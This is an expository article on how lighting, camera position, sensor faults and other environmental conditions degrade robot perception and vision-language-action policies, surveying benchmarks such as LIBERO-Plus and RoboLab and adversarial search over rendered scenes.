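# Environmental conditions that make robot perception fail: how they are found and how failures are explained

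## Robot perception and the conditions that disturb it

Robot perception is how a robot turns sensor measurements, most often camera images, into the information it needs to act. A warehouse arm uses it to find the box it must lift, and a delivery drone uses it to find a clear place to land. Perception also depends on circumstances that have little to do with the task, such as lighting, camera position, sensor noise, and how much of an object is hidden behind another. An environmental factor is any property of the scene or sensor that an engineer can vary, and a condition is a particular setting of one or more factors. A robot that works well under the conditions it was trained in may fail when they change in ways a person would hardly notice. Researchers look for the conditions that cause such failures and try to establish which feature of a condition was responsible.

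### From light to action and back

Suppose a robot arm has to pick up a mug. Light from a lamp bounces off the mug into the camera, whose settings determine how bright the image is. *Camera Exposure Control for Robust Robot Vision with Noise-Aware Image Quality Assessment* (2019) lists the main controls as the aperture, the exposure time and the gain, which amplifies the sensor's signal. A camera with a narrow dynamic range can record only a limited span from dark to bright, so when a scene exceeds that span, parts of the image saturate and lose detail. White balance then rescales the colours so that a white mug looks white under a yellowish lamp.

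Cameras usually make these adjustments automatically, using the mean brightness of the image. *Active Control of Camera Parameters for Object Detection Algorithms* (2017) notes that a longer exposure chosen this way can brighten the picture as a whole but wash out the object of interest, while higher gain adds noise. Room light and image brightness are therefore different quantities, and automatic exposure can prevent the robot's software from detecting a change in room light. Cowling (2026) examined this problem on a physical arm in *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance*.

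The finished image goes to a model, usually a neural network, whose output leads to an action, such as moving the arm a few centimetres to the left. The movement changes the scene and, if the camera is on the robot's wrist, the viewpoint too. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) describes this cycle in four steps: the world is in some state; an observation function turns the state into an image; a policy, the program that maps observations to actions, chooses an action; and a transition function turns the state and the action into the next state. Dim light affects the observation, while a slippery table affects the transition and may not be visible in the image.

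Because each image depends on the last action, errors can build up. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, point out that recent policies often cope with a few unfamiliar images in a row, but a long run of them is likely to cause compounding errors from which the policy cannot recover. A reach that goes slightly wrong leaves the gripper somewhere that no training example covered, which makes the next image even less familiar. This feedback can also help the policy correct an error. If the gripper stops short of the mug, the next image shows the gap and the policy can try again to close it. This is why Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, argue that roboticists should judge the competence of the whole robot as it operates over time, not only the accuracy of its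 model on separate images.

### Where a perception error shows up

Sinha and colleagues use two imagined robots to show how differently engineers can build this loop. Their delivery drone has a chain of separate modules: perception, prediction of what other agents will do, planning, and low-level control of the propellers. Here the perception module is often a classifier, which names what an image shows, or a detector, which also marks where each object is. Its output is explicit, so an engineer can compare the label "bird" with the true answer, "drone", and record a mistake. Han, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems*, model the output of such a system as a function of the robot's state and unmeasured environmental conditions, including lighting and weather, plus noise. They also stress that a fault early in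 the chain spreads to later modules, so a planner that works correctly can still steer the robot into an obstacle.

The other imagined robot is an arm that helps around the house. A single network maps its observations to actions, with no separate planner. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a network of this kind that also takes a written instruction. As *When Does Language Matter?* (2026) defines it, a VLA receives camera images, optional readings from the robot's own body and an instruction such as "put the mug on the plate" at each step, and returns a list of numbers, such as joint velocities or a command to close the gripper. *Characterizing VLA Models* (2026) divides the model into a vision encoder that converts pixels into numerical features, a language-model core that processes those features together with the words, and an action stage that produces the motor commands. The images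 may come from several cameras. By default, *CogACT2* (2026), a recent VLA, takes the current frame from a main camera, one from each of two wrist cameras, and a main-camera frame from one second earlier, so a shadow or a knock to a camera may spoil only one of the views.

A vision-language-action (VLA) model does not have to output a label such as "mug", so its errors are visible only in its actions. When it closes its gripper on empty air, you cannot tell from the action alone whether it misjudged the mug's position, misread the instruction or moved badly towards the right spot. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) describes a clear case in which the camera moves, the arm and objects stay still, and the policy produces a different action from the same physical state.

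### Wrong labels, strange images and failed tasks

Where perception outputs a label, a wrong label does not always make the task fail. A self-driving car that misses an obstacle behind it while moving forward makes the same perceptual mistake as one that misses an obstacle in front, but the consequences are very different. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (Li and Yang, 2023) formalizes this difference. It assumes a planner that chooses the action with the highest expected utility given what perception reports, and it splits any perception error into a planning-critical part, which changes how the actions compare, and a planning-invariant part, which does not.

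In one of Li and Yang's examples, a car two metres wide is on a road six metres wide, and a cone stands between two and three metres to one side of the car's centre line. Hitting the cone carries a penalty of 10, braking hard a penalty of 5, and driving past no penalty, so the car should drive on. If perception places the cone between zero and one metre from the centre line, driving on appears to carry a penalty of 10, and the car brakes unnecessarily. If perception instead places the cone between 1.5 and 2.5 metres away on the opposite side, the estimate is more than twice as far from the truth, but the path still looks clear and the car correctly drives on. The planning-critical part of that error is zero. The amount by which the robot's behaviour changes is not a safe measure of harm either. Li and Yang contrast a wide detour around a cone that does not exist with a slight swerve that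 ends in a collision.

Which errors are harmful also depends on the body that has to act. In the navigation benchmark *VLAN*, Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) treat a low barrier as an obstacle that a humanoid robot may go around but a wheelchair user may find impassable. A robot arm whose gripper opens wider than a mug can still grasp it when the position estimate is slightly off. *Affordance-Aware Interactive Decision-Making and Execution for Ambiguous Instructions* (2026) describes similarly minor position errors, which arose when the robot's own motion degraded the image and did not stop it from completing its tasks.

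Similarly, a model does not always fail on unfamiliar images, and it can fail on familiar ones. Machine-learning researchers describe an input that differs from the training data as out-of-distribution. Night-time images, for example, are out-of-distribution for a drone whose vision model learned only from daytime ones. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) explains that a network may correctly label an artificially brightened photograph but mislabel an ordinary one that closely resembles its training images. There is also no natural point at which a gradually brightened picture becomes unfamiliar. Guérin and colleagues prefer to use a model's scope, the set of inputs on which that particular model is right, which can differ between two networks with the same training data.

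Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, also consider the conditions under which designers intend a system to work. For a runway detector, a hazy approach might fall within those conditions and be missing from the training images, yet cause no detection errors. Unfamiliar images don't necessarily make a robot's policy fail either. Römer and colleagues therefore raise an alarm only when unfamiliar images coincide with high uncertainty in the policy's actions, because images alone would trigger too many false alarms.

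### Conditions and failure rates

A wrong label or a strange image is not enough to establish that a robot has failed, so researchers score the task. A rollout is one complete attempt by a policy, in simulation or on a real robot, and researchers classify it as a success or a failure using a rule chosen beforehand. Hu and colleagues count a predicted path as successful only if it reaches the goal region without a collision. Under a rule about the goal alone, a robot that hit a pedestrian on the way could still succeed. A yes-or-no rule can also miss poorer performance. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) describes rollouts under changed conditions that finish the task, but slowly or with a jitter.

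To compare conditions, one needs a way to write them down. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, describe each condition as a vector θ, a list of numbers with one entry for each thing they can vary. Their list has 25 entries, covering the positions of objects, the position and orientation of the camera, the position of the light, the colour of the table background and the colour of shiny reflections. (Many machine-learning papers use the same letter for a network's internal weights, which are a different thing.) The nominal condition, θ0, is the default setting, in which the policy can do the task. The failure rate at any condition is then

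P_fail(θ) = E[1 − success],

where success equals 1 for a rollout that succeeds and 0 for one that does not. The symbol E stands for the average over everything that still varies when θ stays fixed, such as the random sampling by which many policies generate their actions. A value of 0.3 means that three attempts in ten fail in the long run.

P_fail can't be observed directly, so experimenters estimate it by running the policy k times at the same θ and taking the fraction of failures. The standard error of this estimate is the square root of P_fail(1 − P_fail)/k. Zhao and colleagues use four rollouts per condition during their search, so the raw fraction can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and its standard error is 0.25 when the true rate is 0.5. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take 100 rollouts, which is practical in a simulator but laborious on a real arm. The vector θ also contains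 only the factors that the experimenters chose to include. If it leaves out sunlight through a window, for example, the effect of sunlight will look like randomness in the results, or go unnoticed if there was no sunlight during the tests.

### Existence, frequency and cause

θ and P_fail make it easier to see that people who ask whether a robot is robust may be asking any of three questions.

- **Does a failing condition exist within a permitted range?** Call the range Θ and choose a tolerable failure rate. The task is to find some θ in Θ at which P_fail(θ) exceeds it. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, call the hunt for such counterexamples falsification. Random guessing is slow when failures are rare, so many methods use adversarial search, in which the model's own results guide the choice of what to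 try next. A single confirmed counterexample settles the question. A search that comes back empty does not settle it, although a thorough one adds some confidence.
- **How often does failure occur under realistic conditions?** This requires a distribution p(θ) that describes how likely the robot is to meet each condition in use. The overall failure rate is the average of P_fail(θ) weighted by p(θ), or ∫ P_fail(θ) p(θ) dθ. The same policy can have one rate in a warehouse with constant lamps and another in a kitchen with a west-facing window.
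- **Which component of θ is responsible?** Assigning responsibility to particular factors, or to parts of the robot's software, is attribution. If the arm fails when the light is dim and the camera has moved, the cause may be the light, the camera or an interaction, meaning a joint effect that the separate effects do not add up to.

Finding a failure, estimating its probability and explaining it are different problems, and an answer to one can be nearly useless for another. Suppose a policy always fails under a certain glare and never fails otherwise. If the glare occurs in one rollout out of a thousand, a falsification method that finds it reports a failure rate of 100 per cent under that glare, while the rate in use is 0.1 per cent. Both figures are correct, but neither identifies the cause, because the glare may have come with an unusual camera angle that caused the failures. Han and colleagues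 meet the same difficulty in fault diagnosis, where two distinct faults can set off the same warning test. *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook on autonomous systems by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, brings falsification, the estimation of failure probabilities and explainability into one framework, but each needs different evidence.

### What makes a test fair

A search that can change anything in the environment will soon find uninteresting failures. For example, if the arm has only a camera to locate the mug, no policy could succeed in total darkness, so the failure would show only a limit of the sensor. Dim light is a fair test if the camera still records enough of the mug to locate it. Researchers therefore want task-preserving changes, which leave the correct answer the same and the task possible.

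Changing the lighting on a mug does not change the label a classifier should give it. For a robot, it is better to ask whether the goal stays the same. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) defines observation-level changes as those that alter aspects of the image that are irrelevant to the task while preserving the underlying state and goal. Moving the mug ten centimetres also changes the state, so the arm must move differently, but the instruction still means the same thing and the mug is still within reach. Gao and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of change by asking whether an expert would have to behave differently. They class a change of lamp colour as purely visual and a change in the mug's position as both visual and behavioural. A test can fairly include either kind if it reports their results separately, because failing to aim at a new position is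 a different weakness from failing to recognise an old one.

Some changes make a task impossible without looking extreme. If the instruction is "pick up the red mug" and the only lamp is deep red, a white mug beside it may look the same, removing the only cue that identifies the target. Zhao and colleagues guard against a spatial version of this problem. When their search proposes a scene for "pick up the bowl next to the plate" with the bowl far from the plate, an optimisation step moves the objects just enough to make the instruction true again. They also give no credit to conditions in which every rollout fails. One success proves that a condition is feasible, and requiring one suits their purpose, which includes collecting successful attempts for further training. But the requirement is too strict as a general test of fairness, because a policy may fail every time in light that another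 policy, or a person operating the arm through the same camera, would manage easily.

### Historical background: from pixels to scenes

The first adversarial attacks on neural networks altered two-dimensional digital images, according to the survey *RenderBender* (Hull, Wang and colleagues, 2024). In the classic form, an attacker uses the network's gradients to find a change to the pixel values that is too small for a person to see but makes the network give a wrong answer. Lighting and camera position would not normally produce such a pattern, and the attacker has to alter the image after the camera has taken it. A change to the scene, by contrast, is usually visible, passes through the lens and exposure routine like everything else, and stays in place while the robot moves and takes new images. From 2019, researchers began using differentiable renderers, programs that calculate how an image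 would change if the scene changed slightly. With these they could apply the same gradient-based search to an object's shape, texture and pose, to the lighting and to the camera.

### LIBERO

Much of the work on VLAs uses LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks that Liu, Zhu and colleagues introduced in *LIBERO* (2023). *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) calls it one of the most popular VLA benchmarks. It has 130 tasks, each with a written instruction and human demonstrations for training. Three suites of ten tasks vary the spatial arrangement, the objects and the goals respectively, and a fourth suite of a hundred tasks mixes all of these. The simulator judges success automatically by checking logical statements about the scene, such as whether the bowl is on the plate. Liu and colleagues built LIBERO to study lifelong learning, or how a robot carries knowledge from one task to the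 next. They did not set out to vary lighting or camera position, so researchers who test robustness take the standard LIBERO scene as θ0 and add the disturbances themselves.

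## Tests that change one condition at a time

The simplest way to find out whether a condition harms a robot is to change one factor and leave everything else alone. An experimenter fixes the task and the policy, measures success in the nominal condition θ0, moves factor j to a new setting a, and measures again. The effect of that setting is

P_fail(θ0 with θ_j = a) − P_fail(θ0).

Repeating the measurement at graded settings gives a performance curve for each factor. Because the experimenter sets the factor, a difference larger than sampling error is an effect of that setting on that policy. However, the test measures the effect from only one set of starting conditions. Moving the camera may reduce performance more in a dim kitchen than in a bright laboratory, and a test that starts from the laboratory conditions doesn't measure that difference.

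Factor World (2023) and The Colosseum (2024) extended the method of changing one condition at a time to simulated robot arms, with adjustable factors such as lighting and camera position. Later benchmarks use the same method to test vision-language-action models (VLAs) on a much larger scale.

### How LIBERO-Plus works

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varies seven factors, which it calls dimensions, in 40 LIBERO tasks. The paper reports 21 sub-dimensions, but its appendix describes only the 20 summarised here.

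| Factor | What changes | Test instances |
|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | Distance (1.01 to 2 times the original), position on a sphere around the scene (15° to 75°), direction of view (2° to 10°) | 1,599 |
| Starting position | The arm's initial joint angles | 1,550 |
| Instruction | Irrelevant additions, descriptions in place of names, altered reasoning steps | 1,537 |
| Light | Colour, direction, highlights, shadows on or off | 1,142 |
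| Background | Texture of the room, texture of the work surface | 1,076 |
| Sensor noise | Motion blur, Gaussian blur, zoom blur, fog, distortion as if through textured glass | 1,601 |
| Object layout | Extra objects, a moved or turned target | 1,525 |

Software generates the variants by editing the files that define each LIBERO scene, and a language model rewrites the instructions. Fei and colleagues made 500 variants for each factor in each of four task suites, or 14,000 in all. They then discarded those that most or all of their baseline models solved and balanced the rest across sub-dimensions, which left 10,030. This selection makes the benchmark harder than a random sample of the original variants would be. It also removed 43% of the lighting variants but only 20% of the camera variants.

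*MachEmbodied-U0* (2026) notes that each instance gets a single rollout. The overall score weights each factor by its number of instances. A score for one factor is therefore an average over many settings. With about 1,600 rollouts, this average has a standard error of at most 1.25 percentage points, but one rollout is very weak evidence of the failure rate at any particular setting. The comparison with nominal success is also between group averages, so matched re-runs, such as those in RoboCasa-Shift, come closer to isolating a cause.

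Fei and colleagues also sorted the benchmark's instances into five difficulty levels by how many of four reference models solved each one. All four solved the level 1 instances, exactly three solved each level 2 instance, and none solved those at level 5. The levels therefore reflect how many of these models failed, not how far the camera moved or how much the light changed, and the reference models' success falls from level 1 to level 5 largely by definition. Other models can do much better on the level 5 instances. The VLA in *Leap-VLA* (2026) solved 53.3% of them, compared with 80.4% at level 1.

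### Results by factor

The table gives success rates in per cent. Fei and colleagues measured the first ten models, and *CogACT2* reports the results for the last three. None of the models was trained on the LIBERO-Plus variants.

| Model | Nominal | Total | Camera | Light | Noise | Background | Start | Layout | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 15.6 | 0.8 | 8.1 | 15.2 | 34.8 | 3.5 | 28.5 | 23.0 |
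| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 69.6 | 56.4 | 88.7 | 75.8 | 93.3 | 31.9 | 74.2 | 79.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 55.8 | 10.4 | 76.8 | 49.9 | 93.6 | 38.7 | 69.9 | 70.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on all suites | 97.6 | 67.9 | 55.6 | 92.7 | 78.6 | 91.0 | 21.7 | 68.7 | 81.0 |
| NORA | 87.9 | 39.0 | 2.2 | 45.7 | 12.8 | 58.6 | 37.0 | 62.1 | 65.1 |
| WorldVLA | 79.1 | 25.0 | 0.1 | 43.7 | 10.9 | 17.1 | 27.9 | 38.0 | 41.6 |
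| UniVLA | 95.2 | 42.9 | 1.8 | 69.0 | 21.2 | 81.0 | 46.2 | 31.9 | 69.6 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 53.6 | 13.8 | 85.0 | 79.0 | 81.4 | 6.0 | 68.9 | 58.8 |
| π0-Fast | 85.5 | 61.6 | 65.1 | 73.2 | 74.4 | 73.2 | 21.6 | 68.8 | 61.0 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 68.4 | 55.2 | 88.4 | 73.5 | 91.6 | 31.2 | 74.2 | 77.6 |
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 84.4 | 78.4 | 96.2 | 89.0 | 94.1 | 73.6 | 84.5 | 80.8 |
| UniWAM | 99.2 | 92.6 | 92.0 | 97.9 | 94.3 | 97.6 | 89.5 | 84.6 | 92.2 |
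| CogACT2 | 99.4 | 94.6 | 91.1 | 99.6 | 95.9 | 99.4 | 93.0 | 90.2 | 95.5 |

The 2025 paper became known for its finding that success fell from 95% to below 30% under what it called modest changes of camera viewpoint and starting position. π0, for example, completed 94.2% of the standard tasks, but only 13.8% when the camera was moved and 6.0% when the arm started in a different position. The camera score averages over modest changes, such as turning the camera by 2°, and much larger ones, such as moving it 75° around the scene or doubling its distance.

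The camera test moves only the external camera, so a policy that also uses a wrist camera still has one familiar view. When Fei and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT without the wrist camera, its success rate under camera changes was 10.4%, compared with 56.4% with it. The wrist view also helps explain why lighting changes had little effect on several models. With every image blacked out, success rates fell to almost zero, but with only the external view blacked out, three models still succeeded 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of the time.

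A small drop in success doesn't always mean that a policy perceives well. OpenVLA-OFT still did well when its instructions were reworded, so Fei and colleagues removed the instructions entirely, and its success on one suite hardly changed. They then asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. Success dropped nearly to zero because the arm usually still fetched the original object. Rewording had made little difference because the policy was largely ignoring the instructions. Splitting the layout factor in two exposed a similar weakness. Five of the models lost little when extra objects were added to the table, but the models did much worse when the target was moved, which suggests they had learned where the object usually was.

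### Scores since 2025

These are weaknesses of 2025 models. In November 2026, *CogACT2* reported 94.6% on LIBERO-Plus, averaged over five runs, the highest total in its comparison. The best of the ten models in the original study reached 69.6%. Fei and colleagues raised their own model to 79.5% by training it on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations, and its success under camera changes rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. But the camera angles in that training set differed from those in the test by only 5°, so the gain does not show that the model could handle a very different view.

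CogACT2 learned its LIBERO tasks only from the standard demonstrations, but its earlier training was much more varied and included images with randomly chosen camera positions, brightness, contrast and noise. Its 94.6% success on LIBERO-Plus therefore shows that a model can handle these factors after broad training, but not that it would handle a kind of change missing from that training. On a different benchmark, LIBERO-Pro, it succeeded only 32.7% of the time when the objects were relocated. Even on LIBERO-Plus it failed about 540 instances, which is more than enough to show that failing conditions exist.

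The most difficult factors also vary between models. *Leap-VLA* scored lowest under changes in light (53.5%) and background (55.6%), but reached 77.2% under camera changes. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports nearly the opposite pattern in a model that had 96.2% success from new starting positions and 86.8% under new lighting, but 60.9% when the camera moved. Nominal scores are poor predictors of such differences. *GreenWAM* (2026) reports that the model Fast-WAM scored 97.6% on LIBERO and 49.1% on LIBERO-Plus.

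An average score for a whole factor, such as lighting, can also hide which tasks fail. Under changed lighting, π0-Fast scored 73.2% overall, but it succeeded in 95.3% of the tasks that vary the goal and only 37.0% of those that vary the spatial arrangement.

### When two factors change together

Outside the laboratory, factors rarely change one at a time. Fei and colleagues therefore tested six of their factors in pairs, leaving out the instruction, and ran OpenVLA-OFT 2,000 times for each combination. Let s₀₀ be the success rate with neither change, s₁₀ and s₀₁ the rates with one of them, and s₁₁ the rate with both. Their measure, the compositionality gap, is a covariance calculated among the successful rollouts. With a little algebra, its sign reduces to a simple comparison: the gap is negative when

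s₁₁ × s₀₀ < s₁₀ × s₀₁.

Two changes made together lowered the success rate more than you would predict by multiplying their separate effects. The model succeeded 97.1% of the time under nominal conditions, 57.3% with the camera moved (59% of nominal), and 85.75% with a new background (88% of nominal). Multiplying the nominal rate by both shares predicts 50.6% for the two changes together, but the measured rate was 37.7%. All 15 pairs of changes fell short of such predictions, and the shortfall was statistically significant at the 5% level for 12 of them.

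Whether two factors appear to make each other worse can depend on the rule used to predict their combined effect, so a claim that they interact needs to state the rule. Moving the camera lowered the policy's success rate by 39.8 percentage points, and changing the starting position lowered it by 58.0. If these losses added up, the policy would never succeed with both changes, but it succeeded in 19.05% of rollouts, which is better than predicted. The multiplicative rule predicts a success rate of 23.1%, so under that rule the same result is worse than predicted.

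Testing pairs of factors still covers only a small part of the space of possible conditions. Seven factors with five settings each, plus the nominal setting, give 6⁷ or 279,936 conditions, and a one-factor test covers 36 of them. Such a test can miss a combination of settings that always causes failure. It can also miss a bad setting of a single factor that lies between two tested settings. Finding these worst cases requires adversarial search.

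### Lighting and camera position in RoboLab

The policies in LIBERO-Plus were trained and tested in the same simulator. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) instead took policies trained on real-robot data and tested them in a more realistic simulator. Its one-factor tests used two simple tasks, putting a banana in a bowl and putting a banana and a cube in a bowl.

They report 90–100% success across changes in shadows and colour temperature and a 500-fold range of brightness. Their detailed results support this only for π0.5, the strongest policy. π0-FAST fell to 70% in dim light, and π0 scored 6.7% under changed colours, 0% with strong shadows or overexposure, and 70% in dim light. The results include no nominal success rate for these two tasks, so we can't tell how much of π0's failure the lighting caused. π0 completed only 5% of the full set of 120 tasks in ordinary light, so it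 may simply have been a weak policy. Lighting results from physical robots also disagree.

Camera position had a more consistent effect, and all three policies did worse when the wrist camera moved than when the external camera moved. π0.5 succeeded in 85% of rollouts with the external camera moved and 60% with the wrist camera moved. The rates were 45% and 25% for π0-FAST, and 50% and 10% for π0. The samples were small.

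Yang and colleagues also present this result as a posterior distribution, which describes where the cameras probably were, given that the rollout succeeded. They randomise the camera positions, record each success or failure, and train a neural network to estimate this distribution. Bayes' rule explains how to read it. If the experimenter tries every displacement d equally often, then

p(d | success) ∝ P(success | d).

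The height of the curve is proportional to the success rate. If a policy succeeds 80% of the time with the camera in place and 20% of the time with it well out of place, the curve is four times as high at the first position as at the second. A sharp peak near zero, which the wrist camera produced for every policy, means success depended on keeping that camera near its usual position. A broad curve, closer to what the external camera produced, means the policy tolerated displacement.

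The curve does not show how often the policy succeeds. A policy with success rates of 8% and 2% at those two displacements would produce the same shape as one with rates of 80% and 20%. A peak also does not show the mechanism. In a similar analysis of object positions, success peaked for objects about half a metre from the robot, and Yang and colleagues suspect that this was due to the arm's reach rather than the robot's vision.

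### Why equal levels are not equal doses

A policy that does better at level 3 of dimming than at level 3 of blur does not necessarily handle dimming better. In LIBERO-Plus, level 3 means only that two of the four reference models succeeded. The noise types also have their own severity settings from 1 to 5. Gaussian blur, for example, runs from a width of 1 to a width of 10, and fog from a density of 0.5 to 5. These settings cannot be compared across factors, because smearing across pixels and amount of light have no common unit. A designer could reverse the ranking of blur and dimming just by spacing the dimming steps further apart.

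Xie, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *STRONG-VLA*, tried to put different disturbances on one scale from 0 to 1. They needed such a scale to train policies on gradually harder images. Their benchmark has 28 types of disturbance, 12 of text and 16 of images, and they measure the image disturbances in three ways:

- **Occlusion:** the coverage ratio |O|/|Ω|, where O is the set of hidden pixels and Ω is the whole image. A patch over a quarter of the image scores 0.25.
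- **Noise and colour changes:** the normalised distance ‖Ĩ − I‖₂/‖I‖₂, where I is the original image, Ĩ is the altered one, and ‖·‖₂ is the square root of the sum of squared pixel values.
- **Rotation and shifts:** the size of the movement divided by the largest movement allowed.

Dimming every pixel to half its value gives a distance of 0.5. Additive noise adds a random value to each pixel, and the distance is roughly the standard deviation of the noise divided by the typical (root-mean-square) brightness of the image. The same sensor noise therefore produces twice the distance when the scene is half as bright.

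The three measures have the same range, but their values aren't directly comparable. Painting half of an evenly grey image black gives a coverage ratio of 0.5 and a normalised distance of about 0.71. The coverage ratio also ignores what the patch hides. A patch covering 5% of the image may make no difference if it falls on a wall, but may make the task impossible if it falls on the mug.

Similar caution applies to Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, who tested 17 disturbances in four groups:

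- **Actions:** uniform noise, Gaussian noise, a constant bias, random flips and sudden spikes
- **Observations:** Gaussian noise, dead pixels, motion blur, colour jitter, image rotation and image shift
- **Environment:** an external force, irrelevant objects and changed lighting
- **Instructions:** changed words, changed sentence structure and misleading prompts

Guo and colleagues concluded that VLAs are most fragile to disturbed actions. Action noise equal to 2.5% of the maximum allowable value cut π0's success rate to 52.4%, and 5% noise made it fail completely. The models tolerated much larger percentages of noise in their images, plausibly because errors in actions compound. But 5% of a robot's range of motion and 5% of a pixel's range are not physically comparable, so the finding applies to the scale they chose.

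Their separate finding, that protection against one group of disturbances does not carry over to other groups, depends less on the scale. BYOVLA, a method that finds and replaces distracting parts of an image, raised success by 22.3 points with dead pixels and by 4.0 points on average across the visual disturbances. It made no measurable difference with the other disturbances.

The choice of factors can change which policy looks best. Guo and colleagues found π0 more robust than π0-FAST by 5.1 points, but π0-FAST leads by 8.0 points on LIBERO-Plus. LIBERO-Plus includes tests that move the camera and change the arm's starting position, and π0-FAST has a large advantage on these tests. Guo and colleagues didn't test either change. π0 is also ahead on LIBERO-Plus when the light, background or noise changes.

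### Black and frozen cameras

A camera can also fail outright. In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) compared two such faults in LIBERO: an image that turns black, and one that freezes while the robot keeps moving. They tested π0.5 and another VLA, GR00T, applying each fault to either the external or the wrist camera.

| Fault from the start of the task | π0.5 success | GR00T success |
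|---|---|---|
| External camera black | 28.9% | 51.6% |
| Wrist camera black | 13.1% | 12.2% |
| External camera frozen | 5.8–9.3% across the two models | |
| Wrist camera frozen | 0–3.6% across the two models | |

Freezing the camera image did more damage than blacking it out. On Xie and colleagues' scale, however, a black image scores 1 and a newly frozen one scores 0, because the frozen image is at first identical to the correct one. For the first 20 steps with a frozen wrist camera, the robot's commands pointed in almost the same direction as commands based on live images, but by steps 50 to 79 the directions were almost unrelated.

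Success rates also did not reflect differences in physical danger. In one set of trials, π0.5 succeeded 21.3% of the time when the wrist camera's image was black and never when it was frozen. It knocked other objects out of place in 5.3% of rollouts with the black image and 42.7% with the frozen one. Sustained forces above 100 newtons occurred in none of the rollouts with the black image and 36% of those with the frozen one. π0.5 still succeeded in 77.3% of rollouts when the image went black only after the gripper had closed.

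Some policies also receive proprioception, which is readings of the robot's own joints and gripper. When the wrist camera went black after the grasp, removing these readings raised π0.5's rate of dropped objects from 4.0% to 28.7%. The readings helped much less when the camera froze, because a frozen camera still supplies a plausible but outdated picture.

Suh and colleagues repeated the test on a real WidowX arm that had to put a block in a bowl, with ten trials per condition. π0.5 succeeded in all ten trials with working cameras, nine when the external camera's image was black, five when that image was frozen, and none when the wrist camera's image was black or frozen. In two of the nine successes with a black external image, the arm touched something other than its target on the way.

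## Searching rendered images for views and lighting that a classifier gets wrong

Adversarial search can cover whole robot rollouts, but it is easiest to follow with an image classifier, where each trial takes only one image.

The images come from a renderer, a program that calculates the picture a camera would take of a described scene. Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, write the renderer as a function R. Its inputs are the shapes of the objects (as meshes of small triangles), their surface textures, the background, the camera settings and the lighting. The inputs that the search may change make up the condition θ. A classifier f then converts the image R(θ) into a probability for each label it knows. To make it give a particular wrong label t, the search looks for

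θ* = argmax f_t(R(θ)),

the condition within the permitted range that gives label t the highest probability. If any wrong label will do, the search can lower the probability of the true label instead.

The search follows these probabilities because right-or-wrong results don't show how close the classifier is to an error. A typical renderer and classifier give the same answer every time for the same scene, so P_fail(θ) is either 0 or 1. It is 0 both at a lamp position where the classifier is barely right and at one where it is safely right, whereas the probability of the label differs between the two.

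### Two ways to find a direction

Suppose a classifier gives the label "mug" a probability of 0.80 when a lamp stands at 30 degrees and 0.74 when it stands at 32 degrees. (These numbers are invented.) The slope is

(0.74 − 0.80) / (32 − 30) = −0.03 per degree.

Moving the lamp further in the same direction should lower the probability again, so the search might try 37 degrees, where a straight line through the two points predicts 0.59. It renders the scene there, measures the slope again and takes another step. It succeeds once another label has a higher probability than "mug". But the slope only describes how the probability changes near the current position. At 40 degrees a shadow might slide off the mug and the probability might rise, which could leave the search stuck near a position that lowers the probability only slightly when another would lower it much more. Proving that no lamp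 position causes an error takes a mathematical certificate, which researchers can compute for some image transformations.

Estimating a slope from nearby images in this way is called finite differences. It works with any renderer, but more inputs require more images. Alcorn and colleagues rendered two images for each input, one with its value slightly raised and one with it slightly lowered. They searched over nine numbers, three for an object's position and six for its rotation, so each step took 18 images. A mesh with 10,000 adjustable points would need tens of thousands of images per step.

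A differentiable renderer supplies all the slopes together, using the chain rule:

∂C/∂θ = ∂C/∂I × ∂I/∂θ.

Here I is the image and C is the quantity that the search tries to reduce, such as the probability of the true label. The first factor, which the classifier network can supply, describes how C changes with each pixel. The second describes how each pixel changes with the scene. Ordinary renderers can't supply the second factor because they contain abrupt steps. For example, a pixel at the edge of the mug shows either the mug or the wall behind it. Some differentiable renderers replace these steps with smooth approximations.

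Approximations can remove the advantage of exact gradients over estimated ones. Alcorn and colleagues tested each method on 50 wrong labels per object, with 50 attempts to make a classifier give each label.

| Method | Attempts that reached the chosen label (median) | Probability of that label (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 78% | 0.29 |
| Finite differences | 92% | 0.41 |
| Differentiable renderer | 32% | 0.22 |

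The differentiable renderer produced noisy gradients and cruder images, and it ran several orders of magnitude more slowly. Its result is not directly comparable with the other two. Random search did well, which suggests that classifier errors were easy to find in this space.

### Familiar objects in strange poses

Alcorn and colleagues tested Inception-v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They bought about 100 3D models and kept the 30 most realistic, including a school bus, a fire truck and a traffic light. Inception-v3 correctly labelled 83% of the images rendered from ordinary angles, slightly above its accuracy on real ImageNet photographs, so the 3D models were good enough to recognise.

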